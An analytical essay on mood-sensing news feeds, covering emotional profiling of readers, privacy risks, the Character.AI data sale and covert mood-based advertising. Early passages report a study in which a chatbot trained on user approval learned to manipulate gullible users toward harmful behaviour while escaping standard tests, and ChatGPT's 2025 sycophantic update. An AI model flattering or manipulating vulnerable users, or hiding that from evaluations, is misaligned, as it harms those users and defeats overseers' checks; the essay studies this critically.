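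A real company cannot observe tastes directly, so the team also trained a model to estimate them from past choices. The estimates ranked the systems correctly but overrated the worst one, giving it a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An audit based on such estimates could detect the problem but understate it.

The penalty also suits a wellbeing feed badly, because the feed is meant to change how people feel, and keeping a depressed reader close to their original state would defeat that purpose. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight possible goals for systems that can change people's preferences, and found that each either rewarded undesirable influence or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

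A feed could also treat most readers well and exploit a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot to earn approval from simulated users. Background notes described some of these users as gullible or overdependent. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use, while giving the others sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the change. When the researchers used another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the manipulation sometimes became subtler. A feed's average wellbeing score could hide the same pattern.

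### From simulations to real systems

These experiments show that common training methods can find manipulative strategies when such strategies are rewarded, but not how often they would be rewarded with real people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the system would manipulate its users, and *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) stresses that modelling choices strongly affect simulation results. More lifelike simulated users only partly solve this problem. In *SimUSER* (2025), users played by language models saw only action and horror films for a while and came to rate those genres higher. This matches a known effect of repeated exposure on people, but the researchers say the result needs further validation.

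Evidence of manipulation on real platforms is scarce, partly because outsiders rarely get access and companies have little reason to publish it. But two cases show that changing what a recommender is rewarded for can have emotional effects its designers did not intend.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over content that was merely relevant (Fortune, 2018). One stated aim was to improve users' wellbeing. Employees warned that the change was making the platform an angrier place, according to internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal and described on Slashdot. Facebook defended the change and blamed partisan divisions on history, according to Fox Business. The company later began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, according to a document published by U.S. Congress (2021).

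The other episode involved a chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it three days later. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its main reward signal, as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports. Neither case shows software planning to change people over weeks, as in the simulations. But both began with a reward that seemed reasonable, and the same could happen with a recommender rewarded for keeping a user's pulse calm.

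### What people say they accept

In a 2021 study, Kat Roemmich and Nazanin Andalibi asked 13 American social media users about software that would infer their emotions from their activity and step in to support their wellbeing. Most disliked the idea. They doubted that software could care about them or have the expertise and moral sense of a human helper. A minority reluctantly saw benefits for other people, such as easier access to support. Views depended on whether the software was accurate and sensitive to context, and whether it led to good results. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these opinions are. The demand for accuracy would be hard to meet with current sensors.

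Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024), in *On manipulation by emotional AI*, held ten focus groups with 46 people in all and ran a representative survey of 2,068 UK adults. The focus groups discussed emotion-sensing technology in everyday settings, including homes, transport and workplaces, but participants worried about manipulation mainly in social media and in toys that respond to a child's feelings. They were concerned that such systems would secretly exploit people's weaknesses and, on social media, damage their ability to think rationally.

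In the survey, large majorities were concerned about manipulation in both settings, although the questions included both positive and negative statements. The discussions of social media involved deepfakes, false information and conspiracy theories, so people might be less critical of a feed that only tries to calm them. The findings still suggest that a publisher should not assume readers consent just because they haven't objected.

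### The dispute over the Facebook experiment

The best-known case of a platform altering users' moods without asking them is Facebook's experiment of January 2012. According to the published paper, users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy. Forbes later reported that Facebook did not add the word "research" to that policy until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

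After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern. It said Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow federal research rules, but its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Adam Kramer, who led the study, apologised for the anxiety it had caused. He said the team had wanted to test whether friends' cheerful posts made people feel left out, and had worried that gloomy ones might drive users away from the site.

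The measured effect was tiny, so harm alone can hardly explain the anger. People objected mainly to the secrecy. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and others defended the experiment, arguing that Facebook changes its feed constantly and can learn the effects only by testing them. Meyer and colleagues later found that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. Some of the anger may therefore have been about experiments in general.

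### Whether a feed can be neutral about mood

Meyer's defence suggests a broader reply to critics of wellbeing feeds, that every ranking affects mood. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, argue that anyone who designs how a choice is presented will influence it, and may as well do so for good. The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues supports the factual part of this argument. It found that a ranking built for engagement left readers angrier than a list of the newest posts. A publisher that refuses to consider mood will still affect it, without knowing how.

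This is a good reason to measure the emotional effects of a feed, but it does not justify hiding the goal or collecting data on each reader's body. A publisher can announce that it will show no more than two reports of the same murder in a day, apply the rule to everyone and let people switch it off. The rule requires no data on readers' pulses and gives a sponsor no information about which readers are easiest to frighten.

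## How reactions to single articles add up to a profile of the reader

A single pulse reading is poor evidence of what a reader feels, but a feed can combine thousands of readings into an emotional profile, a stored record of how and when one person tends to react to different kinds of content. Developers of a wellbeing feed have a good reason to build one, because the feed can't pick a calming article without some idea of what calms the reader.

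### An experiment with one participant

Upworthy's editors tested headlines by showing each version to different visitors, so they learned what worked on average. A personalised feed can run the comparison within one reader. It can show a court report on Monday evening and a gardening column on Tuesday, record the reader's pulse and scrolling after each, and keep alternating for months. Many recommenders already experiment in a similar way. Their designers make them sometimes try less certain choices, which they call exploration, because always choosing the articles with the best record so far would never reveal that something else works better.

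A wellbeing feed could store several kinds of result:

| Entry in the profile | How the feed would estimate it | Why a wellbeing feed would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity by topic | Average change in the reader's signals after articles on each topic | To ration the topics that upset this reader most |
| Recovery time | Time from an upsetting article until the signals return to normal | To decide how long to hold back more bad news |
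| Hours of low mood | Times of day or week when the estimated mood is lowest | To choose gentler articles at those times |
| Content that restores calm | Articles after which the reader recovers fastest | To have something suitable ready |

Some existing designs depend on parts of this record. The recommender in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* changes its behaviour when a user has not had a good day for several days, so it has to keep a history of each user's moods.

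The allostatic regulator, which lets the load from bad news fade at a set rate, can add a more revealing entry to a reader's profile. If a feed fits that rate to each person, the rate measures how long they stay upset. One reader's load might halve in four hours and another's in twelve. Anyone with access to these rates could sort readers by them and find the people who take longest to recover, without seeing which articles they had read.

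### How weak readings gain strength

Suppose a feed compares a reader's reactions to crime and politics. It measures each reaction in units of the reader's own standard deviation. Crime truly produces a reaction 0.3 units stronger, but random noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1, so one reading of each topic is nearly useless. Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. With *n* readings of each topic, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the mistake, is:

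standard error = √(1/n + 1/n) = √(2/n)

If the noise follows a bell curve, the feed's chance of ranking the two topics correctly rises as follows:

| Readings of each topic | Standard error | Chance that crime correctly comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 98% |

Someone who reads two articles on each topic a day would supply the hundred readings in about seven weeks.

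With some sensors, though, collecting enough readings would take too long. In the Dutch study of students with Garmin watches, a rise of one standard deviation in felt stress was associated with a rise of only 0.026 in the watch's score. For a difference that small to reach twice its standard error, the feed would need nearly 12,000 readings per topic, which would take about 16 years at two articles a day on each. A signal that responds more strongly to each article, as skin conductance may, would require far fewer readings.

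A feed that compares many topics will also find differences that don't exist. Twenty topics make 190 pairs. Even if the reader reacted identically to every topic, about nine or ten pairs would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

Averaging doesn't remove bias, an error that pushes every reading in the same direction. A reader might always read politics while walking to the station and crime on the sofa. If walking raises their pulse by 1.5 units, and their reaction to crime is actually 0.3 units stronger than their reaction to politics, politics will appear to produce the stronger reaction by 1.2 units. Taking a hundred readings would only make this wrong estimate more precise, and the feed would then show less politics to someone who is bothered more by crime. Discarding readings taken on the move wouldn't help, because that would leave no readings for politics.

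Exploration, in which the feed chooses at random when to offer each topic, can reduce this kind of bias. Some politics stories will then be offered when the reader is on the sofa, and some crime stories when the reader is out walking. Readers still decide what to open, so the correction is incomplete, but the resulting profile should be more accurate than one built from passive observation alone.

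### How much it helps to know the reader

A feed's first predictions of a reader's emotional reactions can be more accurate if it already has some facts about the reader, such as age, politics and news habits. Hu and Collier (2025), in *iNews*, measured how much such facts help. They collected 2,899 posts from the Facebook pages of major British news outlets between April and July 2024, a period that included a general election. They then recruited 291 people in the UK, roughly balanced by age, gender, region and political leaning. Each person answered a long questionnaire, looked at screenshots of about 50 posts, and rated the valence and arousal of their own reactions from 1 to 7, without wearing any sensors.

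About five people rated each post, and they often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 for valence and only 0.15 for arousal. The text of the post explained 13.1% of the variation in arousal ratings, while 47 facts about the person rating it explained 15.2%, so the reader mattered at least as much as the text for arousal.

This supports a topic-by-topic profile less than it seems to, because the analysis tested whether some kinds of people give higher ratings in general, not whether the facts about them predict who will react to which story. Several of those facts also came from questionnaires about how emotional people are, which is close to asking them directly how strongly they will react.

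Hu and Collier's second test is closer to what a feed would do. They had seven AI models predict the arousal ratings of 30 participants. Gemini 1.5 Pro, working from a text description of each post, got these results:

| Information about the person | Exact rating predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 29.4% |
| Questionnaire answers | 36.4% |
| 32 of the person's earlier ratings | 42.1% |
| Both | 44.4% |

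A record of past reactions improved predictions more than the questionnaire did, and the two together helped most. But predictions were worse with only four earlier ratings than with none. The questionnaire answers also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on text from 31.4% to 27.5%. Most predictions came within one point of the true rating even without personal facts, though Hu and Collier caution that always guessing the average would probably do about as well. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. A system that is wrong more than half the time about a single article could still be useful over hundreds of articles.

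### What reactions reveal besides mood

iNews predicts a reaction from facts about the person, political ideology among them. A company could reverse the calculation and estimate the person's politics from their reactions. Suppose 60% of one party's supporters react strongly to a typical story about immigration, and 40% of the other party's do. If a reader is equally likely to support either, one strong reaction raises the probability of the first party only to 60%. If the reader reacts strongly to eight stories out of ten, the odds become 1.5⁸ / 1.5², or about 11 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. These numbers are invented, and the sum treats each reaction as independent evidence, which is generous. It does show how a profile of moods could become a record of political opinions that the reader never gave.

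A jump in skin conductance at a picture of a spider probably doesn't indicate how someone votes. In 2008 Douglas Oxley and colleagues reported that, among 46 Americans with strong political views, those who reacted more physically to threatening images and sudden noises held more conservative positions on subjects such as defence. But Bert Bakker and colleagues repeated the test with 202 people in 2020 and did not find the link. Reactions to political news should be more informative, because the article's subject helps show what the reaction means.

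People's choices are better evidence about them than how much they sweat. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook likes to tell Democrats from Republicans, and their model was correct in 85% of pairs with one of each. Likes revealed less about whether a user's parents had separated, with the model correct in only 60% of pairs. Film preferences also give clues to gender, according to *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025).

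A profile can also reveal information about health. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), researchers used a language model to draw conclusions about people from the data on their phones. Of these conclusions, 8.5% concerned medical conditions, another 2.6% concerned mental health, and a few concerned plans to have a baby or avoid one. Some of the conclusions were wrong, but they were often more accurate and specific than those the advertising industry already draws. They also revealed information about participants' friends and family, who had not consented.

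Some body signals can identify the person they come from. In *NeuroPriv*, Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026) studied brain recordings from 36 people, reduced to 17 summary numbers of the kind a headband might send to an app in place of the raw signal. The numbers were meant for detecting whether the wearer was doing mental arithmetic, which software did with 79% accuracy. From the same numbers, the software identified gender with 86% accuracy and picked the right person out of the 36 with 69% accuracy, compared with about 3% by guessing.

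The result for identity looks more reliable than the others. When the team divided the recordings differently for another test, the same numbers predicted gender with 69% accuracy and age no better than chance, but they still identified the person with 72% accuracy. In the first test, the software may have predicted gender and age well partly by recognising people whose recordings it was trained on. Picking one person from 36 is much easier than picking one from a million, but deleting the names from such data still does not make it anonymous to anyone who has another recording of the same people.

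More common sensors also reveal personal traits. *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that compact summaries of hospital patients' pulse and heart signals predict age and gender. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) reviews earlier research reporting that motion sensors can detect a person's gender, age, height and weight from their walk, and that eye movements reveal a broad range of personal information.

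Work on recommenders in particular has barely begun. At the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval, M. Zaher, a doctoral student at LUT University in Finland, presented *Affective Recommendation Through Physiological and Multimodal User Modeling*. Zaher is studying whether a model can use emotional and body signals to infer sensitive facts that users did not mean to share, and is developing ways to measure that risk. In early findings, brain signals improved predictions when the software combined them with data on content and behaviour, but Zaher has not yet reported how much such a system reveals about its users.

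### How data leaves its first purpose

A reader who lets a feed use pulse readings from a watch to choose articles for calmer evenings has agreed to that purpose, but the company can keep the resulting profile and use it for others. The simplest way is to revise its privacy policy. Even if the company promised to use the readings only for choosing articles, it can add a clause about advertising that few people will notice.

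Shared accounts can expose a reader's feelings without any change of policy. When a family uses one tablet, a parent or partner may guess from a sudden run of gentle articles that somebody has had a bad week. The profile also mixes several people's reactions, so it may describe none of them well. A single login for many services can also expose more about a reader, because it can link data from a watch they bought for running to the news they read in bed.

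Data brokers, companies that buy and resell personal information, can sell a profile to buyers the reader has never heard of. In 2023 Joanne Kim of Duke University contacted 37 brokers about data on Americans' mental health, and 11 were willing and able to sell it. Profiles can also be stolen. A hacker stole therapy records from the Finnish company Vastaamo, and in 2020 patients began to receive demands for money to keep their notes private. An emotional profile would contain less detail than a therapist's notes, but a thief could search it far more quickly.

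Finally, a company can sell the data as part of a sale of the whole company, or separately after it fails. The genetic testing firm 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 with its customers' data among its assets. In August 2026 Google won an auction for data from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, as PPC Land's *google wins bankrupt spirit airlines data for 10 million* (2026) reports. That data is "deidentified", according to the court filings.

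### The sale of Character.AI

People use Character.AI to talk to AI characters, often for months. Its users shared a great deal about their feelings, although it is not a wellbeing feed and has no body sensors. Some confided in characters presented as therapists or doctors about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over harm to its users, and put almost everything it owned up for sale. Disney was already taking on some of its staff and technology, which left the users' data as the main asset for creditors, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

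The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the package also included risk scores the company had assigned to users it had flagged. These scores, which users did not enter themselves and could not easily have known about, are the closest thing in the sale to an emotional profile.

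Users had received conflicting assurances. Character.AI's privacy policy said that the company did not sell personal information for money, but allowed a transfer if the business changed hands. In a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office said that a Character.AI chatbot told people who asked that it would share nothing without their "explicit permission". The office also noted that the company had updated its policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer, and wanted a record of what earlier versions had told users.

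The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it on 14 November. Its backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract, then worth $10 million, required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's privacy promises in the contract would end when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about what it would do afterwards.

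Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when users asked (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Oregon's attorney general added that nothing would stop the buyer from selling the chats again. The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, warned that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*). Before the contract became public, Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, had told Smalley that the old policy would bind a new owner until users consented to a change, though some might consent in return for a reward. She still thought that customers should have to opt in to any sale of their data.

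On 2 December, Character.AI replied to some of this in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The company said the sale was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the new owner would keep the service running and receive the data so that people could still reach their accounts and old chats. Accounts belonging to users under 18 would not transfer, nor would their data. The company also said the new owner was committed to high standards of safety and privacy.

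Leaving out the minors' data is a real concession, although it may miss children who gave a false age when they signed up. For adults, the announcement mentions no limit on resale and no right to have data deleted. It is reasonable to argue that the chats should move to the new owner because the service would be much less useful without them, and the owner of a failed wellbeing feed could argue the same about its profiles. But a buyer can keep a service running and still change how it uses the data. The price also suggests that such records might cost very little, since it comes to about $1.50 for each American account, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

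## How an emotional profile could serve covert marketing

Anyone who bought a set of emotional profiles would want a return, most obviously from advertising. An advertiser could use knowledge of people's moods in four ways, one of which publishers already sell widely.

| Use | Example | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching an advert to an article's mood | An advert for a science fiction series beside an adventurous story | Common practice, based on the article and not the reader |
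| Choosing the moment | A food delivery advert when the reader seems worn out | Tried with rough clues such as sports results; no confirmed case with body sensors |
| Wording the message | A reassuring advert for an anxious reader, a bold one for a cheerful reader | Tested with personality; hypothetical for a mood read from the body |
| Placing sponsored items in a calming selection | A tea company's article on bedtime rituals among the soothing stories | Hypothetical, though labelled sponsored articles are common |

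### Adverts matched to an article's mood

In February 2018 The New York Times began selling advertising space by the emotion an article was likely to arouse, according to Digiday's *The New York Times bets on the ad pendulum swinging back*. Volunteers had read sample articles and picked what they felt from a list of 18 options, which included sadness, hope and "in the mood to spend". Poynter (2019) reports that about 150,000 of these responses went into a model that predicts the emotions each new story will arouse as the newspaper posts it. Advertisers choose an emotion, and the software puts their adverts beside stories predicted to arouse it. The first customer chose "adventurous" to launch a science fiction series. The Times also sells a service that keeps adverts away from upsetting stories.

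The product was still on sale in late 2025 and by then included 42 emotions and 10 motivations, according to MediaPost's *NYT Advertising Blows Past Google Search To Build Its Own Destiny*.

"It's not personal, it's contextual," said Allison Murphy, the executive in charge, in MediaPost's *'New York Times' Newfront Touts New Ad Targets, Food Festival*. The software treats all readers of a story the same way and needs no record of how any of them feels. Readers can see whose advert it is, but the method is still covert because, as Poynter points out, they usually can't see that the advert is there because of the mood the story is supposed to put them in.

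Murphy told Digiday that these campaigns had improved click-through rates by an average of 40% over a control. The Times ran about 50 of them in just over a year, and they were shown more than 30 million times. If an ordinary advert gets one click per thousand showings, a 40% improvement would have brought 12,000 extra clicks. But people who choose adventurous stories may like science fiction anyway, so if the control was the same advert on other pages, the comparison can't separate the effect of mood from readers' tastes. Peter Clark, who runs a media buying company, doubted at the time that anyone had proved an intent to buy.

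Advertisers also can't easily predict which moods will sell. Poynter expected "boredom" to attract few buyers. In *How The New York Times's subscriber-first mindset unlocks opportunities for advertisers*, Joy Robins, the newspaper's advertising chief, later described a museum that placed its adverts on articles tagged with boredom. Those adverts had one of the highest click rates of the museum's campaign, and boredom became its best-performing emotion.

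Other publishers do something similar. USA Today has sold mood-based adverts since 2016 and ESPN since 2018, according to AdExchanger's *Business Insider Embraces Emotional Analysis To Boost Contextual Targeting*. Business Insider joined them after a review of old campaigns found a 10% higher click rate for adverts beside articles that aroused empathy. The review was not an experiment, so its result has the same weakness as the Times' figure. The advertising company Seedtag says its software analyses more than 100 million web pages a day to place adverts this way. A study it ran with a Columbia University neuroscientist found that adverts matching the emotional tone of the page produced 3.5 times the "neural engagement" of adverts placed without regard to it, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Study shows neuro-contextual ads generate 3.5x more neural engagement than standard formats*.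 A stronger brain response does not necessarily lead to more sales.

A wellbeing feed suits this market. In a Digiday survey of 400 media buyers in November 2018, 43% said they avoided advertising next to news, and ad space beside gentle stories should be easier to sell to them. A publisher could therefore make money from calm content without keeping emotional profiles. The Times' model estimates how a story affects readers in general, while profiles could predict which readers it would leave hopeful or frightened.

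### Choosing the moment

Advertisers can guess a person's mood without a sensor if they know what has just happened to that person. Digiday reported that ESPN's LiveConnect tool combined the favourite teams of logged-in fans with live results to estimate how each fan felt. *Alexa Wants to Know How You're Feeling Today*, an Atlantic article republished by MacSurfer, says Spotify has sold advertising space based on the mood of its playlists since 2014. For example, a playlist with many Adele songs suggests that the listener is heartbroken and might buy ice cream and tissues.

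The best-known marketing campaign to use body sensors took place at the Wimbledon tennis tournament in 2015. The carmaker Jaguar, one of the sponsors, gave some spectators wristbands that recorded their heart rate and movement. Other sensors around the grounds picked up the noise and motion of the crowd. Jaguar used the readings in publicity about how it felt to be there. No report suggests that it also used them to decide which adverts the wearers saw.

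Some evidence suggests that timing content by mood can work. In 2015 Martin Pielot and colleagues at the telecoms company Telefónica collected 4,398 reports of boredom from 54 people, and records of their phone use. A model trained on these data could recognise boredom in people whose data were not used in training, with an AUC of up to 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. In a second study, 16 people were more likely to engage with recommended content when the model classed them as bored. The second study is the closest test of the idea, but it was tiny, and the recommendations were not adverts.

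A much larger 2017 study by Chenxi Li and colleagues, of more than six million phone users in China, used the weather as a much cruder clue to mood. Compared with cloudy weather, people bought more in response to promotional messages when it was sunny and less when it rained. Both effects were smaller when the message was about avoiding a loss. Weather also changes people's plans, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from mood.

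Low mood can also make people spend more. In 2008 Cynthia Cryder and colleagues showed 33 people either a sad film clip or a neutral one, then asked what they would pay for a water bottle. The sad group offered almost four times as much. Together, these results suggest that no single mood makes people receptive. Microsoft's engineers seem to have assumed this in patent applications, covered by the press in 2012, on matching adverts to moods. According to IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, one idea was to show weight-loss adverts to unhappy people and electronics to happy ones.

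### Facebook and insecure teenagers

The most serious allegation of mood-based timing concerns children. On 1 May 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document about young people's feelings. The Drum (2017) summarises the claim that the company could tell from posts and engagement when users as young as 14 felt "overwhelmed", "anxious" or "a failure". The document was 23 pages long and used data from more than six million young people in Australia and New Zealand, according to 3B Media News' *Facebook will research you at the request of marketers*. The document also mentioned moments when young people "need a confidence boost".

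Facebook called the article misleading. Its statement, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, said the company offered no tools to target people by their emotional state. According to Facebook, a researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and the company had never used the analysis to target adverts. Facebook admitted that it had shared the research with an advertiser and that the work had skipped the company's own review process.

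Even if all of that is true, the research could still help an advertiser choose when to advertise. Press reports at the time quoted the document as linking Monday to Thursday with building confidence, and the weekend with showing off achievements. A cosmetics company that knew this could buy adverts for teenage girls on Tuesday evenings, using only the ordinary settings for age, sex and time of day. It would reach many girls who felt well, but it wouldn't need to know how any one of them felt.

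Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, made a stronger claim on 9 April 2025, when she testified to a US Senate subcommittee, mainly about the company's dealings with China (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* quotes what she said about 13- to 17-year-olds. She said that the company could identify when they felt "worthless or helpless or like a failure" and passed that information to advertisers, and that advertisers knew people who feel bad about themselves are more likely to buy. She suggested that a girl who deleted a selfie might then see an advert for a beauty product.

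Meta, formerly Facebook, said her testimony was full of false claims. The two accounts differ on whether information about individuals reached advertisers while it was still useful. Wynn-Williams held a senior post and testified under oath, but she worked in policy, not on the advertising system. Neither side has published records of which adverts appeared after which events, which could settle the disagreement. The document does establish that people at the company studied teenagers' insecurity with marketers in mind.

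### Meta's application for an emotion-tracking wearable

In July 2026 journalists noticed a patent application from Meta for a device that would keep a running log of its owner's emotions. The Hacker News (2026) read the application, US 2026/0182881, in detail. It describes a process with several steps:

1. Smart glasses, a watch, a phone or a home speaker records the user's speech and transcribes it.
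2. A model estimates emotion from the words and from tone, pace, sighs and laughter. It can also draw on pupil size, blinking and the posts the user looks at.
3. The software attaches the time, the place and what the user was doing, and keeps the words behind each estimate as a "citation".
4. Over a day or a month, it summarises the user's patterns.

One drawing shows a person's day from a morning video call to a sigh that a speaker picks up at 9:15 in the evening. In the sample summary, this person sighs most before bed and is happiest with friends. Another example links a better mood to the time when the user takes medication, according to Slashdot's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions*. Such a log would hold the main parts of an emotional profile, including when the person feels low and what helps. The citations might also reveal why the person was upset, which a pulse reading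 would not.

The stated purpose of Meta's patent application is fitness coaching. A virtual trainer would ease off when the user sounded discouraged and might "admonish" one who was slacking. But the application's three independent claims, which set out the broadest protection Meta wants, cover the emotional analysis without any coaching. None of the published accounts reports any mention of advertising in the filing. eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026) reports that Josh Golin of Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, nevertheless sees the application as part of an effort to profit from adverts aimed at people's emotional vulnerabilities. His suspicion is reasonable, though unconfirmed, because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising.

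A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, but doesn't require the owner to build it. Meta has applied for a patent but doesn't have it yet. The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) wrongly describes it as granted. The US patent office publishes most applications about 18 months after the first filing, whether or not it later grants a patent, and Meta first filed in December 2024. Large companies also obtain many patents. Amazon, for example, received 1,963 in 2017, according to Good Morning America. A Meta spokesperson said the company might not pursue the idea even if it gets the patent.

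Still, the idea is plausible. In 2020 Amazon began to sell the Halo, a wristband that used the pitch and pace of its wearer's voice to estimate how they came across to others. The Halo did this on the user's phone and then deleted the recordings. Amazon left the microphone out of the next model and discontinued the line in 2023.

### Fitting the words to the reader

The best-known evidence that psychological targeting increases sales comes from three experiments on Facebook users, published in 2017 by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues. They matched adverts to personality, which changes slowly, rather than to mood. Advertisers couldn't select extraverts directly on Facebook, but could select people who had liked certain pages. The team knew from earlier questionnaires which pages extraverts and introverts tended to like, and used those pages to define two audiences.

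In one of three experiments, a beauty retailer's adverts reached about 3.1 million women in the UK. The version for extraverts showed a woman dancing in company, and the version for introverts said that beauty doesn't have to shout. The researchers aimed both versions at both groups. Women who saw the version for their own personality type were about 1.5 times as likely to buy as those who saw the other version. Across the three experiments, matching adverts to personality produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

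The numbers behind these percentages are small. The beauty campaign led to 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 women it reached. If equal numbers of women saw matched and mismatched adverts, the matched ones led to about 236 purchases and the mismatched ones to about 154. The mismatched adverts were written for the opposite personality and may well do worse than ordinary ones, so the gain over an ordinary advert could be smaller.

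Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in 2018. Facebook's software tracks who responds to an advert and shows it to more people like them, so the people who see each advert are not a random part of its audience. Suppose the dancing advert gets its first few clicks from extraverts under 25. Facebook then shows it mostly to young extraverts, while the quieter advert goes to older ones. If younger women buy more make-up online, the dancing advert will sell more to extraverts even if its wording makes no difference. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results, because the bias would have to favour the matching advert in each audience. Their point about the pattern is fair, but only random assignment could rule the problem out, and the experiments did not use it.

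Language models have since made tailored wording almost free. In 2024 Matz and colleagues used very short prompts to have ChatGPT write messages for people with particular traits and values. Across several studies totaling 1,788 participants, the matched messages were more persuasive than unmatched ones. However, participants mostly rated messages in surveys, which doesn't require spending any money.

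The evidence for mood is only indirect. In the experiment by Eknes-Riple and colleagues, readers were more drawn to subjects they disliked when an article's tone matched their current emotion. An advertiser might try matching tone to emotion in the same way to sell an unwanted product. No large field experiment appears to have tested adverts worded to match a mood inferred from bodily signals.

### Sponsored items in a calming feed

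A wellbeing feed could offer advertisers something that a normal news page can't: a place among items that the reader has asked for in order to feel better. The mechanics would be simple. The feed already scores each article by its expected calming effect, and the owner would only have to add a term for money:

score = expected calm + k × payment

Here *k* sets how much a sponsor's payment counts. Suppose an essay about a river has an expected calm of 0.80 and a mattress company's article about sleep has 0.65. If the payment adds 0.20, the mattress article scores 0.85 and ranks first. The article might still be soothing, and if a reader's pulse slowed, that would look like a success in the feed's own data.

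No wellbeing feed is known to sell places this way. The nearest common practice is the sponsored article. The Times published one, "Life on a Train", for the luxury travel company Belmond, as part of a wider campaign that brought 220,000 content views, according to MediaPost. Such articles carry a label, but readers may still not realise they are advertising. In an experiment published in 2016, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a sponsored news article, and only 17 recognised it as advertising.

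In a calming feed, a reader would learn from a label who had paid for an article, but not the most important fact, that the software had placed it at 11 at night because their record showed they were easiest to comfort then. A reader who has turned on a calming setting also has a reason to be less guarded than usual.

### What an imperfect detector earns

Suppose, as an invented example, that people are in a receptive state 20% of the time, and that an advert leads to a purchase 1.3% of the time in that state and 1.0% of the time otherwise. An advertiser who used a mood detector to time adverts would benefit less from this difference the more errors the detector made.

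Without any timing, the purchase rate is the average over all moments:

0.20 × 1.3% + 0.80 × 1.0% = 1.06%

Now add a detector that catches 60% of receptive moments and wrongly flags 30% of the others. Out of 100 moments, it flags 12 of the 20 receptive ones and 24 of the remaining 80. Only 12 of the 36 flagged moments, or one in three, are really receptive. The purchase rate for adverts shown at flagged moments is:

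1/3 × 1.3% + 2/3 × 1.0% = 1.10%

A perfect detector would reach 1.30%. The imperfect one therefore delivers a sixth of the possible improvement, 0.04 percentage points out of 0.24.

| Receptive moments caught | Other moments wrongly flagged | Adverts shown at receptive moments | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | No detector | 20% | 1.06% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% | 1.10% |
| 80% | 30% | 40% | 1.12% |
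| 60% | 10% | 60% | 1.18% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.30% |

Cutting false alarms helps much more than catching more receptive moments, because ordinary moments are four times as common. A personal profile would be most valuable for cutting these false alarms. If the software has learned that a reader's pulse always jumps on the walk to the station, it can stop counting that jump as a sign of emotion.

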